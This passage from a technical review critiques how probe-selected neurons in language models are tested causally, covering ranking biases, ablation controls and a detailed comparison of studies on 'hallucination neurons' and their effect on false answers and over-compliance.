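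However, the test favours the mean-difference ranking. Antverg and Belinkov do not raise this objection, but it follows from the formula. The intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of its mean difference, and the neurons at the top of the ranking get the largest multiples. When a property has two labels, sorting by mean difference therefore produces the largest possible total change for any k, whether or not the model uses those neurons more than others.

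Suppose the coefficients for the first two places in a ranking are 8 and 6. If the top two neurons in the mean-difference ranking have differences of 1.0 and 0.8, their activations change by 8 and 4.8, and the hidden state moves a distance of √(8² + 4.8²) ≈ 9.3. If the top two in the linear ranking have differences of 0.5 and 0.4, the hidden state moves half as far. The mean-difference ranking could score higher simply because it moves the hidden state twice as far.

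The same problem affects the comparison with random and reversed rankings. Antverg and Belinkov report that reversed rankings hardly affected the output when they moved the neurons' values. For the reversed mean-difference ranking, this result is almost guaranteed, since the ranking starts with neurons whose averages barely differ between labels. The Gaussian ranking may also have been at a disadvantage compared with the linear ranking, because the linear ranking's top neurons usually overlapped more with those of the mean-difference ranking.

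A fairer test would rescale the changes so that, for each k, the hidden state moves the same distance under every ranking. Measuring that distance in each neuron's standard deviations would keep outlier dimensions from dominating. The distance should be short enough to keep activations within their usual range, because stretching the smaller changes to match the larger ones would push some neurons even further outside it. The test should also include changes of the same size in random directions on the same neurons. If the mean-difference ranking still had the highest on-target rate, the size of the change couldn't explain it.

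Until someone runs that test, the mean-difference ranking's lead is weak evidence that it finds the neurons a model uses. The linear probe came close to that ranking in XLM-R and beat it on English tense, probably with smaller changes, which makes the probe's results look better. The finding that the model responds to the 50 gender neurons doesn't depend on the comparison between rankings.

### What translation quality can show

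Dalvi and colleagues measured how ablation affects a model's overall performance. They zeroed neurons in their recurrent translation models and computed BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches human translations.

They compared their probe rankings with cross-model correlation, a ranking method that uses no labels. They trained several models for the same task on different data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. This assumes that independently trained models share the neurons that matter most for the task. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in this ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Zeroing the top neurons ranked by variance or by distance from the average did less damage, so the size or variability of activations doesn't fully explain the result.

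In the English–French model, zeroing neurons by the part-of-speech ranking hurt translation less than zeroing them by the cross-model ranking, but more than zeroing them by the cross-model ranking in reverse. Using the semantic-tag ranking did slightly more damage than using the part-of-speech one. Dalvi and colleagues had expected a ranking for a side task to miss some of the neurons most important for translation.

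BLEU scores can't show whether the model uses the selected neurons for parts of speech. Disabling a neuron that tracks position in the sentence could ruin the whole translation, and Dalvi and colleagues found position neurons near the top of the cross-model ranking. Disabling a neuron that only determines verb endings might change one word per sentence and hardly affect BLEU. The bottom of the cross-model ranking is also a weak baseline, and a random set of neurons would have been better.

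A more direct test would be to tag the translations and count how often a property such as part of speech or tense changes while the rest of the sentence stays the same. Dalvi and colleagues mention preliminary experiments of this kind, in which they changed tense neurons and could control whether the translation was in the present or past tense.

### Number units and syntax units

Lakretz and colleagues tested a recurrent language model on one grammatical skill, subject-verb agreement. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys" even though "car" is closer. They checked whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, then zeroed each of its 1,300 units in turn and repeated the test.

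Two units stood out. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for sentences with a second noun between the subject and the verb. Guessing would give 50%.

| Sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | little change |
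| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | little change | little change |

General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these results, because each unit matters only for one grammatical number. Removing unit 776 impairs the model's tracking of plural subjects, while removing unit 988 impairs its tracking of singular ones. The outgoing weights provide independent support, since each unit's weights to singular verbs are clearly separate from its weights to plural verbs, and their signs fit the unit's role.

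Single-unit ablation also missed other units that carried number. No single ablation impaired the model on short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", so Lakretz and colleagues suspected that such units existed. They trained a linear classifier on the activity of all units except 776 and 988 when the model processed the subject, then tested it at later words. The classifier still predicted the subject's number correctly for several words, but around the second noun it became consistently wrong, because the units it used had switched to the number of the latest noun. Predictions from units 776 and 988 stayed accurate.

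A probe trained at the subject could select many units that encode grammatical number, although only two are critical when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. Ablating units one at a time finds those two but misses the group that handles short sentences, because the others in the group can compensate when one is removed.

Lakretz and colleagues found the syntax units with the L2-penalised regression mentioned earlier, which predicted how many grammatical phrases were open at each word. This number tends to be higher for later words, so a unit that only counted words could have received a large weight. To prevent this, they sampled 4,033 word positions so that the number of open phrases was uncorrelated with position in the sentence.

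The network's connections support the causal evidence from switching these units off. One of them, unit 1150, has strong outgoing connections to the two number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes a unit from this group whose activity tracked the link between the main subject and its verb in a range of sentence types. Such a unit could signal when the number units should store a number and release it.

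### Neurons for French text

Gurnee and colleagues tested feedforward neurons that they had found with sparse probes, including the ones for French text and Go code. They set one neuron at a time to zero at every token and measured the change in the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. Zeroing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in a model with 70 million parameters, and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The loss on other text hardly changed in either model.

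A rise of 8% is a large effect for one neuron out of about 12,000. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, so each may contribute less, or other neurons may make up for the missing one. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Ablating several French neurons together would help, because if the neurons compensate for each other, the joint effect should be much larger than the sum of the separate effects.

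The small effect on other text is less informative than it looks. A neuron that is active almost only in French is already near zero elsewhere, so setting it to zero there changes almost nothing. Ablating other neurons that are also active mainly in French would be a harder test of whether this one is special.

A neuron's output weights can also supplement this kind of experiment. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied these weights by the matrix that turns the final hidden state into token scores. The results showed that neurons active on sentence-ending punctuation directly raised the scores of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lower-case ones, which makes sense just before a new sentence. The calculation leaves out any indirect effect a neuron has through later layers.

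### Selecting neurons by their effect

In all these cases except the number units and the cross-model ranking, researchers selected neurons because a property could be read from them, and then checked whether the model used them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the output.

They used pairs of sentence beginnings such as "The parents" and "The parent", where the verb should be "are" in one case and "is" in the other. The output they wanted to explain was the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. For each feedforward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated

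effect ≈ (activation on the first text − activation on the second) × slope,

where the slope measures how much the difference in scores changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly. A neuron that encodes number perfectly but has no influence on the verb has a slope of zero, so it scores zero. A probe would give it a large weight.

Calculating slopes is much faster than ablating every neuron, but a slope is only an approximation to the effect of a real change. Arora and colleagues got the best results with a method called RelP, which computes the slopes after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same output on that text. They then tested the selected neurons in the original model, using mean ablation and two scores:

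faithfulness = (D_selected − D_none) / (D_all − D_none)

completeness = (D_rest − D_none) / (D_all − D_none)

D is the average difference between the two verb scores. The subscript indicates which neurons keep their own activations, and all the others are set to their average values. A perfect selection has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose D is 4 in the intact model and 0 when all neurons are set to their averages. If D is 3.8 when only the selected neurons keep their activations, and 0.2 when only the remaining neurons do, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

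About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, though Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two. The completeness score is especially useful because it tests whether unselected neurons could do the same job. If they could, D would remain high after the selected neurons were ablated. The same test could be run on a probe-based selection.

Selecting neurons by effect also has limits. The 200 neurons are enough for four types of template sentence, but other sentences may involve different neurons. The method can also pick neurons that don't encode the property. In a version without paired texts, Arora and colleagues multiplied the slope by the activation itself. A neuron that always favours "are" over "is" by the same amount could then get a high score even if it carried no information about the subject.

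The gap between the two kinds of selection also appears in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied six language models that can call external tools, such as a search engine, and sometimes call one when none is suitable. They first kept the feedforward neurons that contributed most to their layers' outputs, then fitted an L1 probe to these. Probes with only 2 to 16 neurons could predict an unneeded call before the model began its answer.

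Ke and colleagues found that intervening on the neurons with L1 probe weights did no better than the controls. Adding a direction to each layer's output changed how often the models called tools, far more than adding random directions did. They built this direction from the average difference between correct and failed cases across the whole initial set of thousands of neurons. The L1 probe's neurons were therefore good for detecting the mistake but not especially useful for controlling it. When Ke and colleagues used the whole initial set for detection, random neurons did almost as well, with AUROC at most 0.011 lower.

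### Designing the controls

For interventions, the random neurons should match the selected ones in typical activation size as well as in layer, which was the criterion in the probing tests. This is because zeroing a neuron that averages 6 changes its layer much more than zeroing one that averages 0.2. For feedforward neurons, it is better to match on contribution, which also takes the outgoing weights into account. In experiments that shift activations, the researcher should match the size of the change.

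The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be when the selected neurons have a larger effect than all of them. With 20 random sets, another set chosen at random would also do this about one time in 21. With 100, it would do so about one time in 101.

Random neurons mostly don't carry the property, so a larger effect from ablating the selected neurons doesn't show that they are the only ones that matter. A stricter control ablates unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones within each label. Suppose ablating the selected neurons lowers accuracy on verb agreement by 10 points. If ablating their correlated partners also lowers it by 10 points, the probe has found members of a useful group, but the test doesn't show that they matter more than their partners. If ablating the partners has no effect, the model probably relies on the selected neurons in particular.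 If instead ablating either set alone lowers accuracy by only one point but ablating both lowers it by 40, each set can compensate for the other, and testing one alone would have missed its importance.

The study also needs an off-target measure, one that should not change if the effect is specific. For tense, this could be the share of predictions that keep the same verb, or accuracy on grammatical number. Ke and colleagues measured correct calls on prompts that required a tool, because making a model more reluctant to call any tool would reduce unneeded calls but also prevent necessary ones. Steering on every prompt reduced calls to nonexistent tools but also lowered correct calls. When they intervened only on prompts where the probe predicted a mistake, the average rate of unneeded calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1%.

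Finally, the researcher should vary the strength of the intervention and plot both measures. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) did this while steering a vision-language model towards predicting fear in an emotion task. The table shows the share of "fear" predictions and the balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the emotions.

| Strength | Fear predictions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 61.1% |
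| 1.0 | 17.9% | 33.9% |
| 2.0 | 60.4% | 36.8% |

The second column shows that at a strength of 2.0 the model had largely lost the ability to tell emotions apart, even though this strength produced the most fear predictions. The study rejected both of these strengths and used 0.5, which it chose on validation data and then kept fixed. At that strength, fear predictions rose to 12.9%.

A flat curve has to be interpreted as carefully as a rising one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steered a model along a direction from which a linear classifier could decode the truth perfectly, and found no consistent change in how often the model answered truthfully at small strengths. But the unsteered model never answered truthfully in that test, so the experiment could detect only an increase. Adding the same direction on every trial can also hide an effect, because it may make truthful answers more likely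 on some trials and less likely on others. The study therefore ran another version in which the correct answer determined the direction's sign. When intervening on neurons, researchers should likewise push each example towards the opposite label and choose examples on which the output can change either way.

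## A worked case: hallucination neurons in large language models

Gao and colleagues used an L1 probe to look for neurons that predict hallucinations, which here means plausible but false answers. They concluded that a very small set of feedforward neurons predicts hallucinations, that these neurons influence the model's behaviour, and that they form before the model learns to follow instructions. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the study with different data, penalties and controls.

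### From trivia questions to a list of neurons

Gao and colleagues studied six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and followed the same procedure for each:

1. Ask the model each question from TriviaQA ten times. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers wrongly, leaving out those where it says it doesn't know.
2. Have GPT-4o mark the tokens that state the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".
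3. Calculate every neuron's contribution at each token, and average it over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.
4. Fit an L1 probe to these averages and keep the neurons with positive weights, which raise the probe's estimate that the answer is false.

The contribution score is called CETT. For a neuron with activation z, let v be its column of W₂ and y the layer's whole output. Then

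CETT = |z| × ‖v‖ / ‖y‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A neuron that adds a vector of length 1 to an output of length 50 has a score of 0.02. Gao and colleagues call this a measure of causal efficacy, but later layers may ignore what the neuron adds.

Each response gives the probe two training examples, one from the answer tokens and one from the rest. Only the answer tokens of a false answer count as positive, which is meant to exclude neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact. (The printed formula marks the true answers as positive, which contradicts the text and is probably a misprint.) There are 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives. Two thirds of the negatives aren't answer tokens, so the probe can also lower its loss by giving weight to neurons that merely distinguish answers from surrounding words.

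Gao and colleagues set the penalty by choosing the value of C that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They wanted to avoid selecting neurons that the model needs for language in general. This is sensible when preparing for an intervention, but it means that if TriviaQA performance stays intact under suppression, that is partly a result of how the neurons were selected.

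### How well the neurons detect false answers

Gao and colleagues trained the probes only on TriviaQA. For testing, they sampled one answer per question and kept equal numbers of true and false answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the accuracy for an equal number of random neurons. NQ-Open contains general web questions, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about invented things.

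| Model | Kept per 100,000 neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
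| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The selected neurons beat random ones by 14 to 20 points on TriviaQA and by 7 to 17 on NQ-Open and BioASQ. They failed only for Llama-3.1-8B on NonExist, where they did worse than both random neurons and guessing.

The comparison with random neurons is good evidence that the selected neurons predict false answers, but weak evidence that they are special, because such a small random set is easy to outperform. In Llama-3.1-8B, two per 100,000 is about nine neurons. The comparison also doesn't include a probe trained on all the neurons, or one trained on a second set selected after removing the first.

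Gao and colleagues then applied the probes, unchanged, to versions of the models from before instruction training. The probes still worked, with an AUROC above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models. So the signal was already readable in the earlier models, although this doesn't show that they used it.

### Scaling the neurons

For the intervention, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured over-compliance, where the model goes along with a user or a text when it should object. Their four tests covered false premises, misleading context, pressure to abandon a correct answer, and harmful instructions.

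Over-compliance generally rose with the factor, by about 3.0 points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Some curves were uneven. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the tendency to abandon correct answers rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues suggest that hallucination is a kind of over-compliance, because the model supplies an answer when the user expects one. This is plausible, but evidence that the neurons affect over-compliance doesn't show that they cause false answers. They also concede that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

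The original study reports no scaling test on random neurons. *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, by Nguyen, adds one for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen's L1 probe kept 38 neurons and reached 76.5% accuracy, close to the original 76.9%. Raising the scaling factor from 0 to 3 made the model follow misleading context on 6.3 percentage points more of the questions. Nguyen's progress report, *Week 2*, gives the slope of this increase as 2.09 points per unit of scaling, compared with 0.02 for eight random sets of neurons. This is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed, but the control is the right one, and it supports a real effect on over-compliance in this model. The effect is narrow, since about 86% of the questions had the same outcome at every scaling factor.

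*Week 2* also reports that the selection changed with C. The probe kept 38 neurons with positive weights at C = 1.0 and 219 at C = 3.0. The neuron with the largest weight at C = 1.0 dropped out at C = 0.3, where the penalty is stronger, and ranked fifth at C = 3.0 and eleventh at C = 10. A researcher who examined only the top neuron would have picked one whose rank depended mostly on the penalty.

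A probe on contribution scores averaged over whole responses may also be partly detecting long responses, because Nguyen found that these scores tracked a response's length more strongly than its truth. Gao and colleagues averaged over the answer tokens alone when testing, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it, because false answers can be longer than true ones.

### An audit on two Gemma models

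Cavus and colleagues proposed five checks for claims of this kind and applied them to Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They fixed C at 1.0 and kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, positive or negative.

Cavus and colleagues describe their labelling as stricter than the original, but both studies kept only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers. More importantly, Gao and colleagues left out questions that the model declined to answer, while Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as incorrect. A question that the model refused ten times would therefore count as a hallucination, and the probe might select neurons that predict refusal.

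The detection results were as follows, out of 348,160 neurons in each model.

| Data set | Gemma: neurons | Gemma: AUROC | MedGemma: neurons | MedGemma: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

Nguyen's probe kept 38 neurons in the same Gemma model at the same C, counting only those with positive weights. The two studies arranged and labelled their training examples differently, so the same C did not give sets of similar size.

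Cavus and colleagues report larger detection "gaps" than the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they define the gap as AUROC minus 0.5, while the original figures they quote (0.149, 0.150 and 0.110) are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons. They also attribute those figures to a different model family, although the figures match the Gemma-3-4B row in the table above.

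Balanced accuracy allows a fairer comparison, because the original test sets had equal classes. For probes trained on TriviaQA, Cavus and colleagues got 71.2% on TriviaQA, 78.1% on BioASQ and 65.3% on NQ-Open. The original figures for Gemma-3-4B were 76.9%, 71.0% and 70.7%. Detection therefore replicated, but it was better than the original only on BioASQ.

### Are these the only neurons that would work?

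Three of the five checks test whether the selection is unique. The table gives the results for Gemma and the level at which Cavus and colleagues would raise a concern. The TriviaQA column comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons.

| Check | Level of concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | over 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
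| Average Jaccard similarity between bootstrap fits | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of the L1 selection that is also in an L2 selection of the same size | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

All three data sets fail all three checks. Cavus and colleagues conclude that L1 picked representatives from groups of correlated neurons, as the theory predicts, and that the results don't support the claim that these particular neurons encode hallucination.

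The correlation result is the strongest of the three, although Cavus and colleagues calculated the correlations over all the training examples rather than within each label. This may have inflated the BioASQ figure, where the classes were easy to separate, but it can't explain the NQ-Open figure. An AUROC of 0.63 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between the classes, which would give two otherwise unrelated neurons a correlation of only about 0.05. All four neurons selected on NQ-Open had a partner with a correlation above 0.7.

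The bootstrap check is stricter than it looks. If two fits select four neurons each and agree on three, their Jaccard similarity is 3/5, or 0.6, which fails. For sets of ten, a similarity of 0.47 means that about six neurons appear in both, whereas chance would give almost none. The check also used only five resamples. "Moderately stable" is a fair description, and much the same as the one Cavus and colleagues give. They acknowledge that their thresholds are empirical guidelines without a firm theoretical basis.

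*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports similar instability in five other models. When each L1 probe was retrained with five random seeds, the sets of selected neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467. Vaddi and Vaddi take this overlap, which is far above chance, as a sign of a genuine signal. But if only the starting point of the fit changed, as their description suggests, a fully converged L1 fit should normally have selected the same neurons each time.

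### Different neurons, similar predictions

The last of the five checks compares selections across data sets and models. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The TriviaQA selection in Gemma and the BioASQ selection in MedGemma shared three neurons.

One of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also among the four neurons selected in Gemma on both TriviaQA and BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing it further but did not ablate it by itself.

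The probes nevertheless transferred between data sets. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma, with balanced accuracy in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 (71.2%) | 0.868 (78.1%) | 0.721 (65.3%) |
| BioASQ | 0.626 (50.2%) | 0.969 (91.3%) | 0.646 (50.0%) |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 (62.2%) | 0.809 (54.0%) | 0.702 (67.6%) |

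The BioASQ and NQ-Open probes had no neurons in common in the overlap analysis, yet each did better than chance on the other's questions. This fits the view that many neurons carry the same signal, but it doesn't identify that signal, which could be answer length or a tendency to refuse. Transfer was also often useless in practice. On NQ-Open, the BioASQ probe tended to score false answers higher than true ones, but with its original cut-off its balanced accuracy was no better than guessing.

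Vaddi and Vaddi found much poorer transfer across six domains that were more varied: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and faults in computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons for different kinds of knowledge.

A simpler explanation is that the tasks have different answer formats. The financial task, for instance, is to classify the sentiment of a sentence. If a model wrongly outputs "neutral" much more often than "positive", a probe can predict its errors just by detecting "neutral", which won't help with trivia. Transfer was best between law and science (0.698 and 0.722). Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to structured reasoning, but both data sets are also multiple-choice. Some transfer scores fell well below 0.5, which could happen if the same output word tends to be wrong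 in one task and right in another.

### What suppression did to accuracy

Cavus and colleagues also tested the neurons causally, on 500 questions with five random seeds. The random neurons came from the same layers as the selected ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and data set | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons at zero |
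|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.4. The difference is one point, or about five questions in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random ones raised it by 1.8. Because random suppression changed accuracy by more, the 0.9-point drop is weak evidence of an effect specific to the selected neurons.

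Cavus and colleagues report statistically significant effects beyond random baselines. But they used McNemar's test to compare the model under suppression with the unchanged model, not with the model when random neurons are suppressed. The test therefore can't show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

The p-values are also questionable. On BioASQ, a change of 0.9 points is four or five answers out of 500. Even if five answers had changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, an exact two-sided McNemar test would give p = 0.06, but the paper reports 0.026. The researchers probably pooled the answers from the five seeds. If the seeds reused the same questions, those answers are not independent, and the reported p-value is too small.

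A further problem is that suppressing these neurons made the model less accurate. If they drive hallucination, we might expect the opposite. Cavus and colleagues still count this result as support for the original causal claim.

The two could be reconciled if suppression makes the model refuse some questions it would have got right. The scoring rule counts refusals as wrong, so accuracy might fall even if the model also gave fewer false answers. But doubling the neurons also lowered accuracy in both models, which looks more like general disturbance. Counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would help distinguish these explanations. Cavus and colleagues also did not check whether the intervention harmed the models' other abilities, and they call this the most important follow-up.

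Vaddi and Vaddi measured the rate of wrong answers directly, on up to 200 held-out questions per domain in three models. Setting the selected neurons to zero was expected to lower the rate but raised it by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). Tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 points. Changing random neurons had almost no effect. They conclude that the selected neurons are useful for detecting hallucination but not effective for controlling it.

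### Medical questions

*Readable but Not Controllable* reaches the same conclusion for four models on four sets of medical questions. Its main probe uses an L2 penalty on the standardised activations of a single layer. An additional L1 probe kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons (15% to 27% of the layer), whereas Cavus and colleagues kept ten or fewer in a whole model. The medical study had about 20,000 examples, so the same C would mean a weaker penalty. Neither count measures how many neurons are involved in false answers.

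The study also compared two measures of a neuron's activity, CETT and the output of the layer's nonlinear function. Probes on the two measures performed almost equally well. But when the researchers ranked neurons by how well each one separated true from false answers, the top-50 lists for the two measures shared only one to four neurons.

The researchers intervened on the neurons with the highest CETT scores in the layer where detection worked best. This shifted the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.0002 to 0.0096, narrowly includes zero. Stronger steering did not reliably change the share of correct answers. Unlike Cavus and colleagues, the researchers tested the selected neurons directly against controls. None of the 16 combinations of model and data set showed a significant difference after correction for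 multiple tests, but some of those tests had fewer than 50 false answers and could easily have missed an effect.

A high CETT score only means that a neuron adds a lot to its layer's output, so these results don't show that the best detectors fail to control the model. The researchers also steered along directions that separated true from false answers and found no reliable control, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

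There is a more basic doubt about what the main probes detected, because they could do well just by recognising which data set a question came from. They covered all four data sets together, and error rates varied widely between the sets. BioMistral, for example, was wrong on 61% of the questions in one set and 4.5% in another. The study's counts are enough to calculate the AUROC of a rule that scores each question only by its data set's error rate.

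| Model | Probe on all four sets | Data set's error rate alone | Probe within the largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing which data set a question came from is enough to reproduce nearly all of the probes' results. Only Llama's probe was clearly good at finding errors within the largest data set. Differences between the data sets may also explain much of the study's finding that 300 random neurons match selected ones, since even random neurons can probably be used to distinguish exam questions from questions about research abstracts. There is no reason to expect neurons that identify the type of question to control whether the answer is right.

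### False citations

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* reports the most favourable causal results. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B to list academic references from memory and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). For each field, they fitted an elastic net, with 80% of the penalty on the L1 term, to CETT scores averaged over that field's tokens.

They then applied the stability selection described earlier and kept only neurons with positive weights, which left between 30 (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles) out of 1.77 million. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, no neuron passed. This is a good check against chance, but it does not rule out neurons that track something associated with errors, such as an obscure topic.

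The table shows the percentage of correct entries when the researchers changed the neurons selected for that field.

| Field | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

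Suppressing the selected neurons gave results that were on average 8.6 points better than suppressing random ones, but only 1.0 point better than leaving the model unchanged. The other 7.6 points come from random suppression making the results worse. Titles and authors improved by about six points each, years and venues got worse, and DOIs barely changed. Each condition had only about 100 references, so six points is about six references.

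It is strange that zeroing so few random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered title accuracy by 16 points, when Nguyen's random sets had almost no effect in a much smaller model. The study also gives a single random result for all five fields, although the selected sets differ in size by a factor of seven, so the control can't match them all in size. Until someone explains this drop, the comparison with random neurons is hard to interpret.

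Amplifying the neurons had larger effects and lowered accuracy in all five fields. But multiplying the title neurons by four also reduced the share of correct authors to zero and of correct DOIs to 2.4%, so it damaged the whole reference. The study has no control that amplifies random neurons. Its p-value of 0.031 treats the five fields as the sample and is the smallest this one-sided test can give with five pairs.

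The improvements for titles and authors are worth following up, because general damage to the model should not make its answers more accurate. Repeating the experiment with several hundred references, and with random sets of neurons matched by size, layer and contribution, would show whether the improvements are real.

### Why the results differ

The next table compares the selection steps and the effects. Changes are in percentage points except for the medical study, which reports the size of the shift in output.

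| Study | Selection | Outcome | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | L1, C = 1.0, positive weights | follows misleading context (factor 0 to 3) | +6.3 | about 0 |
| Cavus and colleagues | L1, C = 1.0, all non-zero weights | correct TriviaQA answers (zeroed) | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | L1, C chosen by detection AUROC | wrong answers (zeroed) | +0.2 | about 0 |
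| *Readable but Not Controllable* | highest CETT scores in one layer | shift in output | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| *Where Fake Citations Are Made* | mostly L1, stability selection, positive weights | correct fields, average (zeroed) | +1.0 | −7.6 |

The choice of penalty probably isn't the main reason the results differ. Nguyen used the same penalty, C and model as Cavus and colleagues, but only Nguyen found a clear effect beyond the random baseline. The number of neurons may matter, since Nguyen changed 38 neurons and Cavus and colleagues changed nine. Keeping neurons with negative weights may matter too. These neurons lower the probe's estimate that an answer is false, so zeroing them together with positive-weight neurons could make the effects cancel.

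The outcome seems more important. Whether a model follows a misleading text depends on the balance between the prompt and what the model learned in training, and a small intervention can change the result when the two are closely balanced. This fits Nguyen's finding that only 14% of questions ever changed. But if the model never learned who won a prize in 1931, suppressing a few neurons won't supply the name. At most, it could make the model answer "I don't know", and a test that scores only correct answers would miss this.
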